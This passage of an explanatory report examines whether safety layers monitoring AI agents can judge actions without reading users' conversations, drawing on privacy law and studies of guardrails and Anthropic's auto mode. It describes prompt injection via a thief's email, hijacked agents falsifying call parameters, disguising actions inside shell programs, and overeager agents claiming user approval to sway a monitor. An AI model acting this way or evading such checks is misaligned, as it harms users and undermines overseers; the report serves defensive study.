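Article 9 sets a stricter rule for special categories of data, which include data about health, religion and sexual orientation. It prohibits processing them unless an exception applies, and legitimate interest isn't one of the exceptions. If the woman mentioned an injury, a layer that read the message would be processing health data. The ICO says that organisations need both an ordinary legal basis and an Article 9 exception when an agent uses such data. It adds that explicit consent may be hard to obtain unless people have a genuine choice, for example because the service also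 works without the data. If a layer reads every conversation, its operator can't know in advance which ones contain special category data, so it would need an Article 9 exception that covers all of them.

### What have regulators written about guardrails?

The ICO and the AEPD both published documents on agents in early 2026, and both expect organisations to control what agents do. The ICO considers a system poorly implemented if there is no way to monitor or stop its activity. It also says organisations should not give agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future", and compares this restriction with least privilege. It doesn't apply the restriction to whatever monitors the agent, though the same reasoning readily applies there.

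The ICO comes closest to discussing safety layers when it suggests that organisations may need a separate system, or another agent, to monitor logs, interpret them and intervene. It leaves open what such a monitor may read, and its *Innovation opportunities* lists the extent and types of personal information needed to govern agents as a valuable area of research. The ICO's report isn't formal guidance, as Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* points out.

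The AEPD's recommendations are more specific. They include guardrails on the parameters an agent passes to tools, guardrails on what the tools return, and mandatory human supervision for tools with greater impact. The first of these is the parameter check from the running example. The document is for organisations and doesn't cover domestic use, so it applies more directly to a bank's own agent than to the woman's personal assistant.

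It also recommends a minimum standard called the Rule of 2. An agent should not, without human supervision, combine all three of the following:

- processing input that nobody has verified, such as email from strangers;
- access to sensitive information;
- automatic actions with effects inside or outside the organisation.

On the evening of the theft, the assistant does all three: it reads the thief's email, has access to the woman's accounts and proposes a transfer. The rule would require a person to approve the transfer, and the AEPD separately lists payments among the irreversible actions that may call for human approval. Neither recommendation requires the layer to read what she wrote. But the AEPD also recommends filtering data passed between an agent's steps, possibly with small language models, to catch injected instructions and unnecessary personal data. Such a filter would have to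 read some content, though not necessarily the conversation.

### Can a company log actions without logging conversations?

A company must minimise the personal data it keeps while meeting other duties that give it reasons to keep more. Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, including the continuing confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems. This is a reason to have a safety layer, because a hijacked agent can expose personal data as well as steal money. But Article 32 doesn't specifically require the company to log conversations, and the company must secure every copy it stores.

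Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which is separate from data protection law, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Providers and the organisations using the systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A household assistant that moves money on request doesn't obviously belong to either group.

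The Act specifies minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. For these, the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 refers to events. A record of each tool call, its time and the layer's decision fits that description, so logging actions alone is probably enough for many agents. It is less likely to be enough when the conversation determines the outcome. If an agent interviews job applicants and rejects one, a log containing only "application rejected" would do little to reveal a discriminatory question.

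For traceability, the AEPD recommends recording the information that goes into and comes out of an agent's reasoning, along with the sources and services it uses. It also recommends that components shared between different processes, such as language models, record only the origin and type of each request and not its content. A controller can follow both recommendations by keeping any necessary content in its own log for the process concerned, while the shared components keep none. A safety layer could follow the same division by recording that it allowed a transfer at 21:14 without keeping a copy of the message that led to it.

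The data a safety layer reads also affects what the company has to store. The AEPD recommends that companies be able to repeat a decision, for example by keeping the inputs that produced it. If the layer reads only the transfer's parameters and account data, those inputs are a few lines long. If the layer also used the conversation, the company would have to keep it to reproduce the decision.

The GDPR lets people request a copy of personal data about themselves, so if the vendor stores the woman's conversations, her husband could ask for the data about him that they contain. The law also protects her, because his right to a copy must not harm the rights of others, but she would be relying on someone at the vendor to notice the shelter's name and remove it.

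### The American rule on medical records

US health privacy law has a similar principle, the "minimum necessary" standard. The privacy rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to make reasonable efforts to limit health information to the minimum needed for the purpose. The rule covers far fewer organisations than the GDPR and wouldn't apply to the woman's assistant, but it would apply to a hospital's agent that books appointments or sends referrals.

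The standard doesn't restrict disclosures to a healthcare provider for treatment, so a doctor can get a patient's full history without first deciding which parts are relevant. Where the standard does apply, an organisation may not use or request an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify needing all of it. It must also identify which staff need access to which kinds of information. This suggests a similar division for AI agents: the agent helping the patient may need the full history, but the operator of the layer checking a referral would have to justify each part of the record that the layer receives.

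## What can be judged from the tool call alone?

A company can hardly justify a safety layer that reads the conversation if one that doesn't read it works just as well. How well the second kind works depends on the facts it gets instead. One can write it as a function:

decision = *f*(tool, parameters, caller, backend state)

For the 4,000-euro transfer, the caller is the woman, whom the bank identified when she logged in. The backend state includes who holds each account. What she writes to the assistant can change the decision only by changing one of these four inputs. Some layers add a fifth input, a log of earlier tool calls and their results.

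An attacker can falsify some of these inputs more easily than others. The agent writes the parameters, so anyone who controls the agent controls them too, but the caller's identity comes from the login and the backend state comes from the bank's records. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a bulk discount, where the customer's status comes from a login token that the model can't alter, while the order quantity comes from the model.

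### Seven checks on the transfer

This rule set for the woman's bank starts with the checks that need the least information. The layer allows only calls that pass all seven checks.

| Check | Rule | Information needed | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid form | Two account numbers, a positive number and a memo of at most 20 characters | The call | A transfer of "everything" |
| Allowed tool | The agent may list accounts and transfer money, but not apply for loans | The tool's name | A loan in her name |
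| Limit on values | At most 5,000 euros | The amount | 40,000 euros, because the agent added a zero |
| Allowed destination | The money goes to an account on an approved list | The destination and the list | A payment to the thief's own account |
| Ownership | The caller is a holder of the account that pays | The caller's identity and the bank's records | A payment from another customer's account |
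| Order of calls | The agent has listed the accounts and has not yet made a transfer for this request | A log of earlier calls | A second 4,000 euros, because the bank's reply got lost |
| Origin of data | Both account numbers appear in the list the bank returned | A log of earlier results | A transfer between the wrong accounts, with a number copied from an old email |

The approved list is easy to check, but it goes out of date. If the woman opened her own account this morning, a list from last month doesn't contain it, and the layer blocks her transfer. For transfers between a customer's own accounts, the bank could instead check its records to see who holds the destination account.

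The full set of rules still allows the transfer that the thief requests by email, because the money goes to the woman's own account. The transfer even passes the check on origin if his email tells the assistant to list the accounts first, since the account numbers then come from the bank. Another rule could require her to confirm any transfer made after the assistant has opened an email. That rule can be applied using only the log of calls, but it would also interrupt her on the first evening if the assistant had opened the shelter's email before moving the money.

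Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the more demanding checks add to a plain list of allowed tools in *Sapien*, a system from Google. They assumed that an attacker already controls the agent and tested whether the rules still allow any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, a list of tools for each task blocked 82.7% to 86.8% of 949 attacks, depending on the model. Rules that also restricted parameters, order and origin blocked 93.2% to 95.2%.

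The difference was larger on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, where the attacks used tools that the task needed. The list blocked 32.4% of 212 attacks, and the fuller rules blocked 64.6%. A list would have the same weakness for a bank's assistant, because it has to include the transfer tool for the assistant to do its job.

Agents with these rules completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents without any rules. Some failures came from rules that were too literal, such as one that checked for "London Luxury Hotel" when the database contained "London Luxury".

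### A rule language in commercial use

AWS sells a layer of this kind as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. It became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools intercepts each request and checks it against rules in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. With shortened names, a rule for the woman's transfer could look like this:

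```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"bank-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "customer-17" &&
  context.input.amount <= 5000 &&
  ["SHARED", "HERS"].contains(context.input.to)
};
```

The part in round brackets identifies the type of caller, the tool and the gateway. The conditions check the amount, the destination and which customer is logged in. Cedar denies any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it.

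According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a rule's condition can refer only to the caller's login details and the input parameters of the present call, so it can't use the user's messages. Cedar, the language the rules are written in, also excludes loops and stored state, so evaluation is fast and software can analyse a set of rules mathematically before anyone uses it. For example, it can find a rule that accidentally permits every discount, or two rules that contradict each other.

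The same restrictions rule out several checks in the table. A Cedar rule in this product can't look up who holds an account or count earlier transfers. It also can't apply Brooker's rule of one refund per order, so the shop's refund software would have to enforce that rule.

If the agent supplies the missing fact as a parameter, the layer has to trust the agent to report it correctly. AWS gives a rule that refuses refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but the order date is itself a parameter of the call. An agent could get a late refund approved by writing a more recent date, unless the refund software checks that date against the real order.

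A product that uses Cedar can still read the user's conversation. Since June 2026, companies have been able to add content filters to the same Cedar policies to detect prompt injections and sensitive data (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). The filters can examine inputs to tools, other agents and models. If a company also routes its model calls through the gateway, those inputs include the conversation.

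### What else can a decision depend on?

Research systems use some of the facts that Cedar rules lack. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a layer whose rules are programs in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They give five things that can determine whether a well-formed call is permissible:

- the backend state, such as who holds the shared account;
- earlier actions, such as whether the agent looked up the accounts;
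- what the user has been shown, such as the sum and the destination;
- a prior authorisation, such as her approval of this transfer;
- whether the agent has already attempted the operation.

LEANGUARD allows a call only if at least one rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds and no prohibition applies. All relevant rules must also evaluate without an error, so missing data can't count as approval. LEANGUARD records each call before the tool runs, so an agent can't, for example, send 4,000 euros a second time while the result of the first attempt is unknown.

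The user's approval is the item closest to the conversation. LEANGUARD's design gets it from a confirmation screen outside the agent's control. Each confirmation works once and covers one exact action, including its parameters and the state of the account at that moment, so approval for 4,000 euros can't authorise 5,000. Text in a tool result never counts as evidence, so the thief's email can't establish approval by claiming that the user has already agreed.

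Sankar and colleagues tested LEANGUARD with five Qwen models on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. LEANGUARD stopped 1,702 calls, some for more than one reason. Of these, 551 had an invalid form, 268 concerned something the customer didn't own, and 411 came before a required step such as verifying the customer's identity. About a fifth of the total, 338 calls, were changes the customer had not confirmed. The call's parameters and a database lookup would not have revealed the missing confirmation.

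The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without LEANGUARD and 70.9% with it when each refusal came with a reason, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the system tested still relied on the conversation. A separate model stood in for the confirmation screen and read the visible dialogue to decide whether the customer had agreed, and it was sometimes wrong. LEANGUARD's proofs don't cover this step from free-form conversation to a record of consent.

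They also tested LEANGUARD on DTap, a platform for attacking agents, with recorded permissions for reading but none for writing. Attacks that addressed the agent directly succeeded in 5.9% of cases, down from 57.9%, but the agents completed only 12.5% of legitimate tasks, down from 53.1%. A layer configured this way would keep both the thief and the woman from moving her money. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, completion stayed at about 75%.

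### How many rules can program code enforce?

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examines how far symbolic guardrails, which are checks written in ordinary program code, can replace a model's judgement. A symbolic guardrail rejects every call that breaks its rule, whereas a model's judgement only makes such a call less likely to get through.

In a review of 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents that use tools, 49 have no rules for the agent, and 19 give only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Seven have rules precise enough to check, and the remaining five were unclear. Developers therefore often test agents against unwritten expectations, which code can't enforce.

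Next, they took three benchmarks for narrow agents and classified each requirement. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements in scope, or 74%:

- 42 of 51 for an airline's customer service agent (τ²-Bench);
- 17 of 18 for a voice assistant in a car (CAR-bench);
- 34 of 57 for an assistant that handles medical records (MedAgentBench).

Simple checks were enough for 95% of the 93. The other five, all in the medical set, needed rules about the order of calls or tracking of where information flows.

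Finally, they ran the agents with and without guardrails. Agents in both conditions had the full rules in their instructions.

| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, without guardrails | Tasks completed, without guardrails | Tasks completed, with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

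With guardrails, violations necessarily fell to zero in every row, because the researchers counted only violations of rules that the guardrails enforce. The rates without guardrails are more informative, since they show that agents often break rules they have just read. Both models are more than a year old, though, and newer ones probably break rules less often.

Completion rates didn't fall in any row, which is evidence against the common objection that guardrails stop agents from doing their work. The gains for the airline, however, were too uncertain to rule out chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal with an explanation helps the agent correct the call and try again instead of finishing with a wrong result.

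The 95% figure doesn't show that a safety layer can judge actions from the call's parameters alone, because some checks that code can enforce need other information. The most common check in the study, validation of the call, often compares it with a database, for example to find out whether a flight has already departed. Another kind of simple check requires the user to confirm through a fixed procedure. A layer can get the backend state and the user's answer without reading the conversation, so the result is still encouraging for a blind layer that has both.

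Some of the airline and medical guardrails also depend on the agent to supply true information. The airline's original tool for cancelling a ticket takes only the ticket number. The guarded version also requires the customer's ID and checks it against the ticket owner's. This catches an agent that confuses two customers, but a hijacked agent that has the owner's ID can enter it. Taking the ID from the login instead would prevent this.

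Not all of the 33 requirements that code can't enforce are relevant to a safety layer that judges actions. Some concern the agent's tone, and others forbid it to invent facts. The layer would not check these even if it could read the conversation. But an agent's replies can do real harm, which other safeguards would have to prevent. In tests by Sankar and colleagues, attacks whose harm lay in the agent's reply still succeeded in 30.2% of customer service and travel cases with LEANGUARD, compared with 41.0% without it.

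Other unenforceable requirements do concern actions. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and checking whether she asked requires the conversation. Hong and colleagues suggest replacing this with a weaker but more precise rule that blocks the compensation tools until the customer's response is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce that rule only if it receives her response. With a fixed button labelled "request compensation", a safety layer could check whether she had asked without reading the conversation.

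The medical figures need more caution because software, rather than a hospital, generated that policy. GPT-5.2 produced 50 of its requirements, and an automated hazard analysis produced the rest. Leaving it out doesn't weaken the result, because code could enforce 59 of the 69 requirements (86%) in the two policies that came with their benchmarks. A more serious limitation is that the study could only classify rules that someone had already stated precisely, and those rules were for narrow agents.

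### Why are general-purpose agents harder?

A narrow agent has a fixed range of tasks and only the tools for them, while a general-purpose agent takes almost any request and may control a whole computer. Hong and colleagues found that none of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had general rules precise enough to check. An airline can write down when a refund is allowed, because its agent does little else. A general-purpose assistant may plan a holiday and then pay a builder, so the right rule depends on the task.

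Tiffany and colleagues therefore have a model write new rules for each task. If the user asks the agent to refund someone who paid her last week, the rules require the agent to read the list of transactions first, and then allow a payment only if the recipient is listed as a sender and the amount is also in the list.

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) also use a model to write rules for each task, on top of any fixed rules that an organisation sets. On AgentDojo, this reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%; the initial rules, before any updates, reduced it to 2.5%. They acknowledge that such rules can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs, such as one that tricks the agent into favouring one of several valid products.

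In both systems, plain code makes most of the decisions about individual calls, but the model that writes the rules reads the user's request. The results therefore show how well a check works once a model has translated the request into rules, not what a layer could do with no information from the user. If the woman names the shelter in the same message as her request, that model receives the name too.

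Tools that can do almost anything cause a different difficulty. The transfer tool has a separate parameter for the amount, but a tool that runs commands on a computer may have only one parameter, which can contain a whole program. That program could log in to the bank and read the amount and destination from a file, so neither would appear in the tool call. The layer could search the text for suspicious words, but programs can disguise those, and no checker can work out in advance what every possible program will do.

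Browser control has a similar problem. An agent that operates a mouse may call `click(412, 630)`, which could press "next page" or "confirm payment". The layer would need the contents of the screen to distinguish the two, and the screen may show the woman's messages.

Existing systems often refuse such tools. LEANGUARD blocks tools whose effects it can't model, such as general shell commands, and calls to these tools made up 13% of those it stopped during attacks on DTap. For their tests on Toolathlon, Tiffany and colleagues removed a tool that runs Python programs, although a handful of tasks would otherwise have used it. They kept the terminal but required a rule for each command, for example that it must be `grep`, a text-search program.

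Developers can also replace a broad tool with several narrow ones. In Hong and colleagues' medical test, the original agent, which composed its own web requests to the records system, broke a rule in 39% of tasks. With eight specific tools instead, and still no guardrails, the rate fell to 23%. On tasks in which the user tried to manipulate the agent, the rate fell from 78% to 62%. Task completion dropped from 64% to 59%, but rose to 67% once the researchers added guardrails to the narrow tools.

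When an agent does need to run programs, the layer can check their effects instead of their code. In Brooker's design for agents in the cloud, programs run in an isolated environment whose network connections lead only to the gateway. A program can calculate anything there, but to move the 4,000 euros it has to call the transfer tool, and the layer again receives two account numbers, a sum and a memo. If an assistant instead uses the browser on the woman's own laptop, where she is already logged in to her bank, there is no such gateway between the assistant and her account.

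## How much worse does the layer judge when it cannot see what the user said?

Even if every payment goes through a gateway, a blind layer receives the same call on both of the woman's evenings. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof implies that it must then be equally likely to allow the transfer on both. The number of mistakes this causes depends on how common each kind of evening is.

### The fewest errors a blind rule can make

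A bank's safety layer might receive 1,000 transfers that look identical to it, of which customers authorised 990 and thieves made ten. Allowing them all would miss ten thefts, while blocking them all would stop 990 legitimate transfers. Tossing a coin for each transfer doesn't help, since it would miss five thefts and stop 495 legitimate transfers on average.

More generally, let *q* be the unauthorised share of a group of calls that look alike to the layer. Allowing the whole group is wrong for *q* of the calls, and blocking it is wrong for 1 − *q*. Any rule must therefore get at least the smaller of these two shares wrong, which is 1% here. The minimum error rate across all calls is the average of these smaller shares, weighted by the number of calls in each group. A group in which every call is authorised, or none is, adds nothing to this minimum, so not seeing the conversation does no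 harm there.

Suppose the layer also receives a yes-or-no signal of whether the customer authorised each transfer. The signal catches 90% of unauthorised transfers and wrongly flags 1% of authorised ones. If the layer blocks every flagged transfer, it stops nine thefts, misses one and blocks about ten authorised transfers.

A cruder clue, such as whether the agent had just opened an inbox, also helps. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 transfers came just after it did, and nine of the ten thefts are among them. Blocking those 50 would stop nine thefts but also 41 legitimate transfers.

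| Rule | Thefts missed | Customers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 10 | 0 |
| Block everything | 0 | 990 |
| Block after an inbox was opened | 1 | 41 |
| Block what the signal flags | 1 | about 10 |

Whether a rule is better than allowing everything depends on how bad a missed theft is compared with a wrong block. The signal is better if a missed theft is more than 1.1 times as bad, the inbox rule if it is more than 4.6 times as bad, and blocking everything if it is more than 99 times as bad. The total number of errors is a poor way to compare the rules because it counts both mistakes equally. The signal leads to about 11 errors, one more than allowing everything, but most banks would gladly interrupt ten customers to stop nine thefts. No single ratio fits every transfer, because a wrong block that delays most customers by a minute could harm the woman far more.

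A safety layer can read the user's whole request and still lack the deciding fact, if that fact is in a policy kept somewhere else. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) illustrates this with 64 pairs of requests involving contact details. Within each pair, the task, the contact and the agent's proposed reply were identical to the byte, but a separate policy allowed one reply and forbade the other. A rule that had only the text was right in 64 of the 128 cases, and a rule that consulted the policy was right in all 128. Xiao constructed the pairs to have this property, so they don't measure how often it occurs in practice.

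The fact that determines the right decision may also not exist yet. *CAGE* (2026) contains a parallel proof about layers that decide before a tool runs. Even if such a layer has read the user's request and everything since, it can't take account of what the tool will return, so it faces the same limit whenever two possible results call for different decisions.

The signal's 90% and 1% figures would be hard to measure for a real system. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) points out that software can predict whether a call will exceed a budget and later check whether it did, but it can't check what a user intended in the same way. Any signal of authorisation is therefore an estimate. This is less of a problem for a theft, which the woman would report to her bank, than for a request such as "sort out my finances", where she may not know exactly what she permitted.

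### How often is a layer wrong when it does read the messages?

Anthropic's auto mode is a useful comparison because it reads the user's messages and the company has published its error rates. It also affects many people. By November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on three of its plans, which will extend its use beyond programming.

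The design covers four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may try to help but go further than the user wanted. It may also misjudge the consequences, follow injected instructions, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the layer to the first two because it had real examples of them. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of a program's code. The agent tried to delete the branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer.

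Many calls never reach the language model that judges the agent's actions, because fixed rules let the agent read files and edit those in the current project. The model judges most other calls, such as shell commands and web requests, using only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.

It does so in up to two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it flags a call, a second stage reasons at length about the same material and can overrule the first.

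Anthropic reports the false positive rate (the share of acceptable actions the layer blocks) and the false negative rate (the share of dangerous actions it lets through).

| Test | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions by overeager agents | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
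| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The complete layer blocked only 0.4% of acceptable calls, or about 40 in every 10,000, but it let through 17% of the overeager actions, or about nine of 52. The true rate is uncertain with so few cases, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample is small because it includes only actions that an agent attempted in an employee's real session and that someone then denied or flagged.

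In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the layer recognised that the agent was about to delete something or overwrite shared work, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), which doesn't obviously permit overwriting the project's history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the layer's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

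Reading the conversation can cause errors as well as prevent them. If the user approved a transfer of 4,000 euros on Monday and the agent proposes another on Thursday, the layer may mistake the Monday message for permission. A layer that had never seen that message wouldn't have this reason to allow the second transfer.

A layer may also mistake an agent's words for the user's. Some agents delegate parts of a task to other agents, and the first agent's instructions appear where the user's message would normally be. From inside the second agent's session, everything it does looks authorised. Anthropic's solution is to check the task when it is delegated, while the layer can still compare it with what the user wrote.

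### What happened when Anthropic removed the messages

Anthropic also tried a version of the layer that received only tool calls. It missed fewer dangerous actions than the other versions Anthropic tried, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. This is the most direct evidence from auto mode on how the layer judges without seeing the user's messages, but Anthropic describes the result in one sentence and gives no figures.

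This is what one would expect from the 1,000 transfers. A layer that cannot see the conversation can always miss less by blocking more. Auto mode's first stage does this, missing 6.6% of the overeager actions, compared with 17% for both stages together, but producing 21 times as many false positives. Without the false positive rate of the version that saw only tool calls, nobody outside the company can tell whether it judged danger better or just blocked more readily. If that rate was 1%, many companies might accept it in return for privacy, but at 20% most users would probably switch the layer off.

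Adding the agent's prose and the tool results to the record made the layer worse at judging the overeager actions. Anthropic attributes this to the longer record being harder to read and giving the agent more room to influence the decision. An agent trying to finish its task may write that the user has already approved a deletion, and a layer that reads this may allow the deletion. Leaving out the tool results also protects the layer from prompt injection.

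If an agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, a layer that can't see tool results can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or invented it. In the transfer example, the layer would see that the agent had listed the woman's accounts, but not whether the bank's response included the two account numbers. The origin check in the rule set for her bank would catch a wrong number, because ordinary code can compare two account numbers without a language model reading the results.

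These comparisons suggest that the user's own messages are a better source of context than the agent's replies. They also suggest that, at least for programming agents, the errors a layer makes because it can't see the conversation are largely wrong blocks. Anthropic says a wrong block in Claude Code usually leads to a single retry, because the agent receives the reason and finds another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the layer hands the decision to the user. A programming agent can often find another command, but the woman has only one shared account and one account of her own, so an agent looking for another way to move the money would probably propose the same transfer again.

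### How much do facts about the environment help?

In August 2026, Anthropic published further tests of auto mode, some of which it commissioned from outside firms. The largest test compared auto mode with people. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks and approve or reject the agent's requests for permission. Once per session, the vendor replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had rejected.

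The testers also became less likely to reject dangerous commands as a session went on. They rejected about 17% early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had no projects of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful than real users. But in ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests.

We learn little from the test about how much the user's messages help, because a clearly dangerous command looks dangerous without them. A layer that couldn't see the conversation might also have caught many of the 937. But the test does weaken the case for asking the user to confirm every doubtful call. If such a layer asked the woman to confirm 50 harmless actions, she might confirm the thief's transfer without reading it.

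Another test is more informative about what a layer needs to know. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real programming sessions and told Anthropic which ones had got past the layer. Anthropic then improved the layer, mainly by giving it more facts about the environment:

- whether the destination of code is public, private or trusted;
- whether the user's project contains unsaved changes that a command would destroy, according to git, the program that tracks versions of the code;
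- explicit rules about which data are secret or sensitive, and where the agent may access and share them.

Apollo tested the improved layer on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved layer caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the layer, so it may overstate the gain on new ones. Anthropic doesn't report how much each kind of fact contributed, and part of the improvement may have come from the new rules.

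The first two items in the list are backend state, which a blind layer could also have. Uploading code is routine if the destination belongs to the user's team, but a leak if anyone can read it. The upload command may be the same in both cases, and the user's messages may not mention the difference. For a transfer, the equivalent fact is the bank's record of who holds the account. Apollo's test shows that a layer that reads the user's messages makes some of its errors because it lacks facts from outside the conversation. It doesn't show that backend state can replace the conversation, because the layer had the user's messages both before and after the change.

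Auto mode no longer lets users authorize some actions. The layer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. Users who want to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Where a company has made such a rule, the layer can judge just as well without seeing what the user said, because no message could change the answer.

Another comparison from August is weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's systems had already flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not assigned to the two modes at random, so the sessions may have differed in other ways.

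The security company Trajectory Labs also ran 720 prompt injection attempts, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, so the layer had almost nothing to stop. Anthropic, which sells the product, published all these figures.

### Thirty-five pairs of identical actions

A direct test of whether a layer recognises authorisation must keep the action the same and change only the permission. Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) did this in *MobileGrail* for agents that operate a phone by tapping the screen. Their layer is a small language model that can run on the phone. Before each tap, it receives the user's request, the current screen and up to three earlier steps.

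It also keeps a running record of the task in two parts. The first lists what the user has authorised, including details the agent has looked up, and separately notes instructions from other sources and actions that conflict with the authorisation. The second lists what the agent has already done. In the paper's example, a user wants to send money to someone whose number is in a chat app. The agent finds the number in its second step but selects a different recipient in its sixth. By the time the agent is ready to confirm the payment, the screen with the right number is no longer among the recent steps, so only the record still contains that number.

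Zhang and colleagues assembled 35 pairs of recordings. In one recording of each pair, the agent commits a violation, and in the other it takes the same action with the user's authorisation. The layer gets a pair right only if it blocks the first action and allows the second. They trained versions of the layer with different parts of the record missing, then tested each version on these pairs and on a larger set of 210 violating tasks and their harmless counterparts.

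| What the layer remembers | Pairs right, out of 35 | Violations blocked | Harmless tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation and progress | 22 | 82.8% | 20.5% |
| Progress only | 7 | 73.1% | 31.9% |
| Neither | 7 | 72.8% | 35.7% |
| Progress and a free-form summary | 18 | 77.6% | 23.8% |

Without its record of authorisation, the layer showed no sign that it could tell the permitted action from the forbidden one. It got seven of the 35 pairs right, about what chance would produce. Judging each action by coin toss would get a quarter of the pairs right on average, or just under nine, and always giving both actions the same answer would get none.

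On the larger set, too, the layer without the record made more errors of both kinds, blocking fewer violations and interrupting more harmless tasks. In Anthropic's test, removing the user's messages had reduced the number of missed violations. The two results are compatible because a layer with less information can still make fewer errors of one kind by making more of the other, but it can't avoid both.

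However, the weaker version in this test still received the user's request and the recent screens, so the fall from 22 pairs to seven measures the loss of a running record of authorisation. A layer that cannot see the request might do even worse. But the model is tiny by current standards, with only about two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training), and a larger one might have inferred more from the request alone.

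The test therefore can't show how much worse the layer judges when it sees none of the conversation, but it does suggest that the form of the information matters. The layer got 18 pairs right with the free-form summary, four fewer than with the structured record, although its outputs were 60% longer with the summary. If that holds for other agents, a short statement that the woman authorised 4,000 euros to her own account could be more useful to a layer than a long description of her evening. A difference of four pairs out of 35 is weak evidence by itself, but the layer also let significantly more violations through with the summary on the larger set.

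### Harms that no single call reveals

Some actions cause harm only in combination. Suppose the woman's assistant saves the shelter's address in a note. Two days later, while tidying the family's files, it gives her husband access to the folder containing the note. Both actions are ordinary, and a layer that judged each one separately would probably allow both.

This is the main argument for *AgentDoG 1.5*'s design, in which the guard model reads the agent's entire record. *AgentDoG 1.5* counts a record as unsafe if any step in it is unsafe, and notes that trouble may first appear in the agent's plan, a tool's response or the later reuse of old information, even if the final answer looks harmless. Its risk categories include attacks that combine several tools, and saved memories that carry bad information from one session into another.

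A guard with the full record still makes many mistakes. On ATBench, a benchmark of 1,000 agent records with about nine turns each, the best version of AgentDoG classified 78.4% correctly, compared with 73.7% for the general-purpose model GPT-5.4. That version of AgentDoG missed 24% of the unsafe records and wrongly flagged about 19% of the safe ones, as calculated from its published scores. All the models had the full record, so the scores don't measure how much worse they would have done with less.

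Some of the context for harms that take several steps isn't in the conversation. To stop the assistant from sharing the folder, a layer would need evidence that the folder contains the shelter's address and that the husband isn't supposed to have it. It could get the first fact from the earlier call that saved the note, or from a label marking the file as private. The second fact isn't in any database, so unless the woman marked the note as private herself, it is only in what she told the assistant.

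An agent can also cause harm by leaving something undone. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "obligations" for actions that safety requires but the agent hasn't performed. For example, the woman's assistant might download a bank statement to the family laptop to find her account number. That is allowed, but the assistant should delete the file afterwards. If it doesn't, a safety layer has nothing to block, because the harm comes from a call the agent never made.

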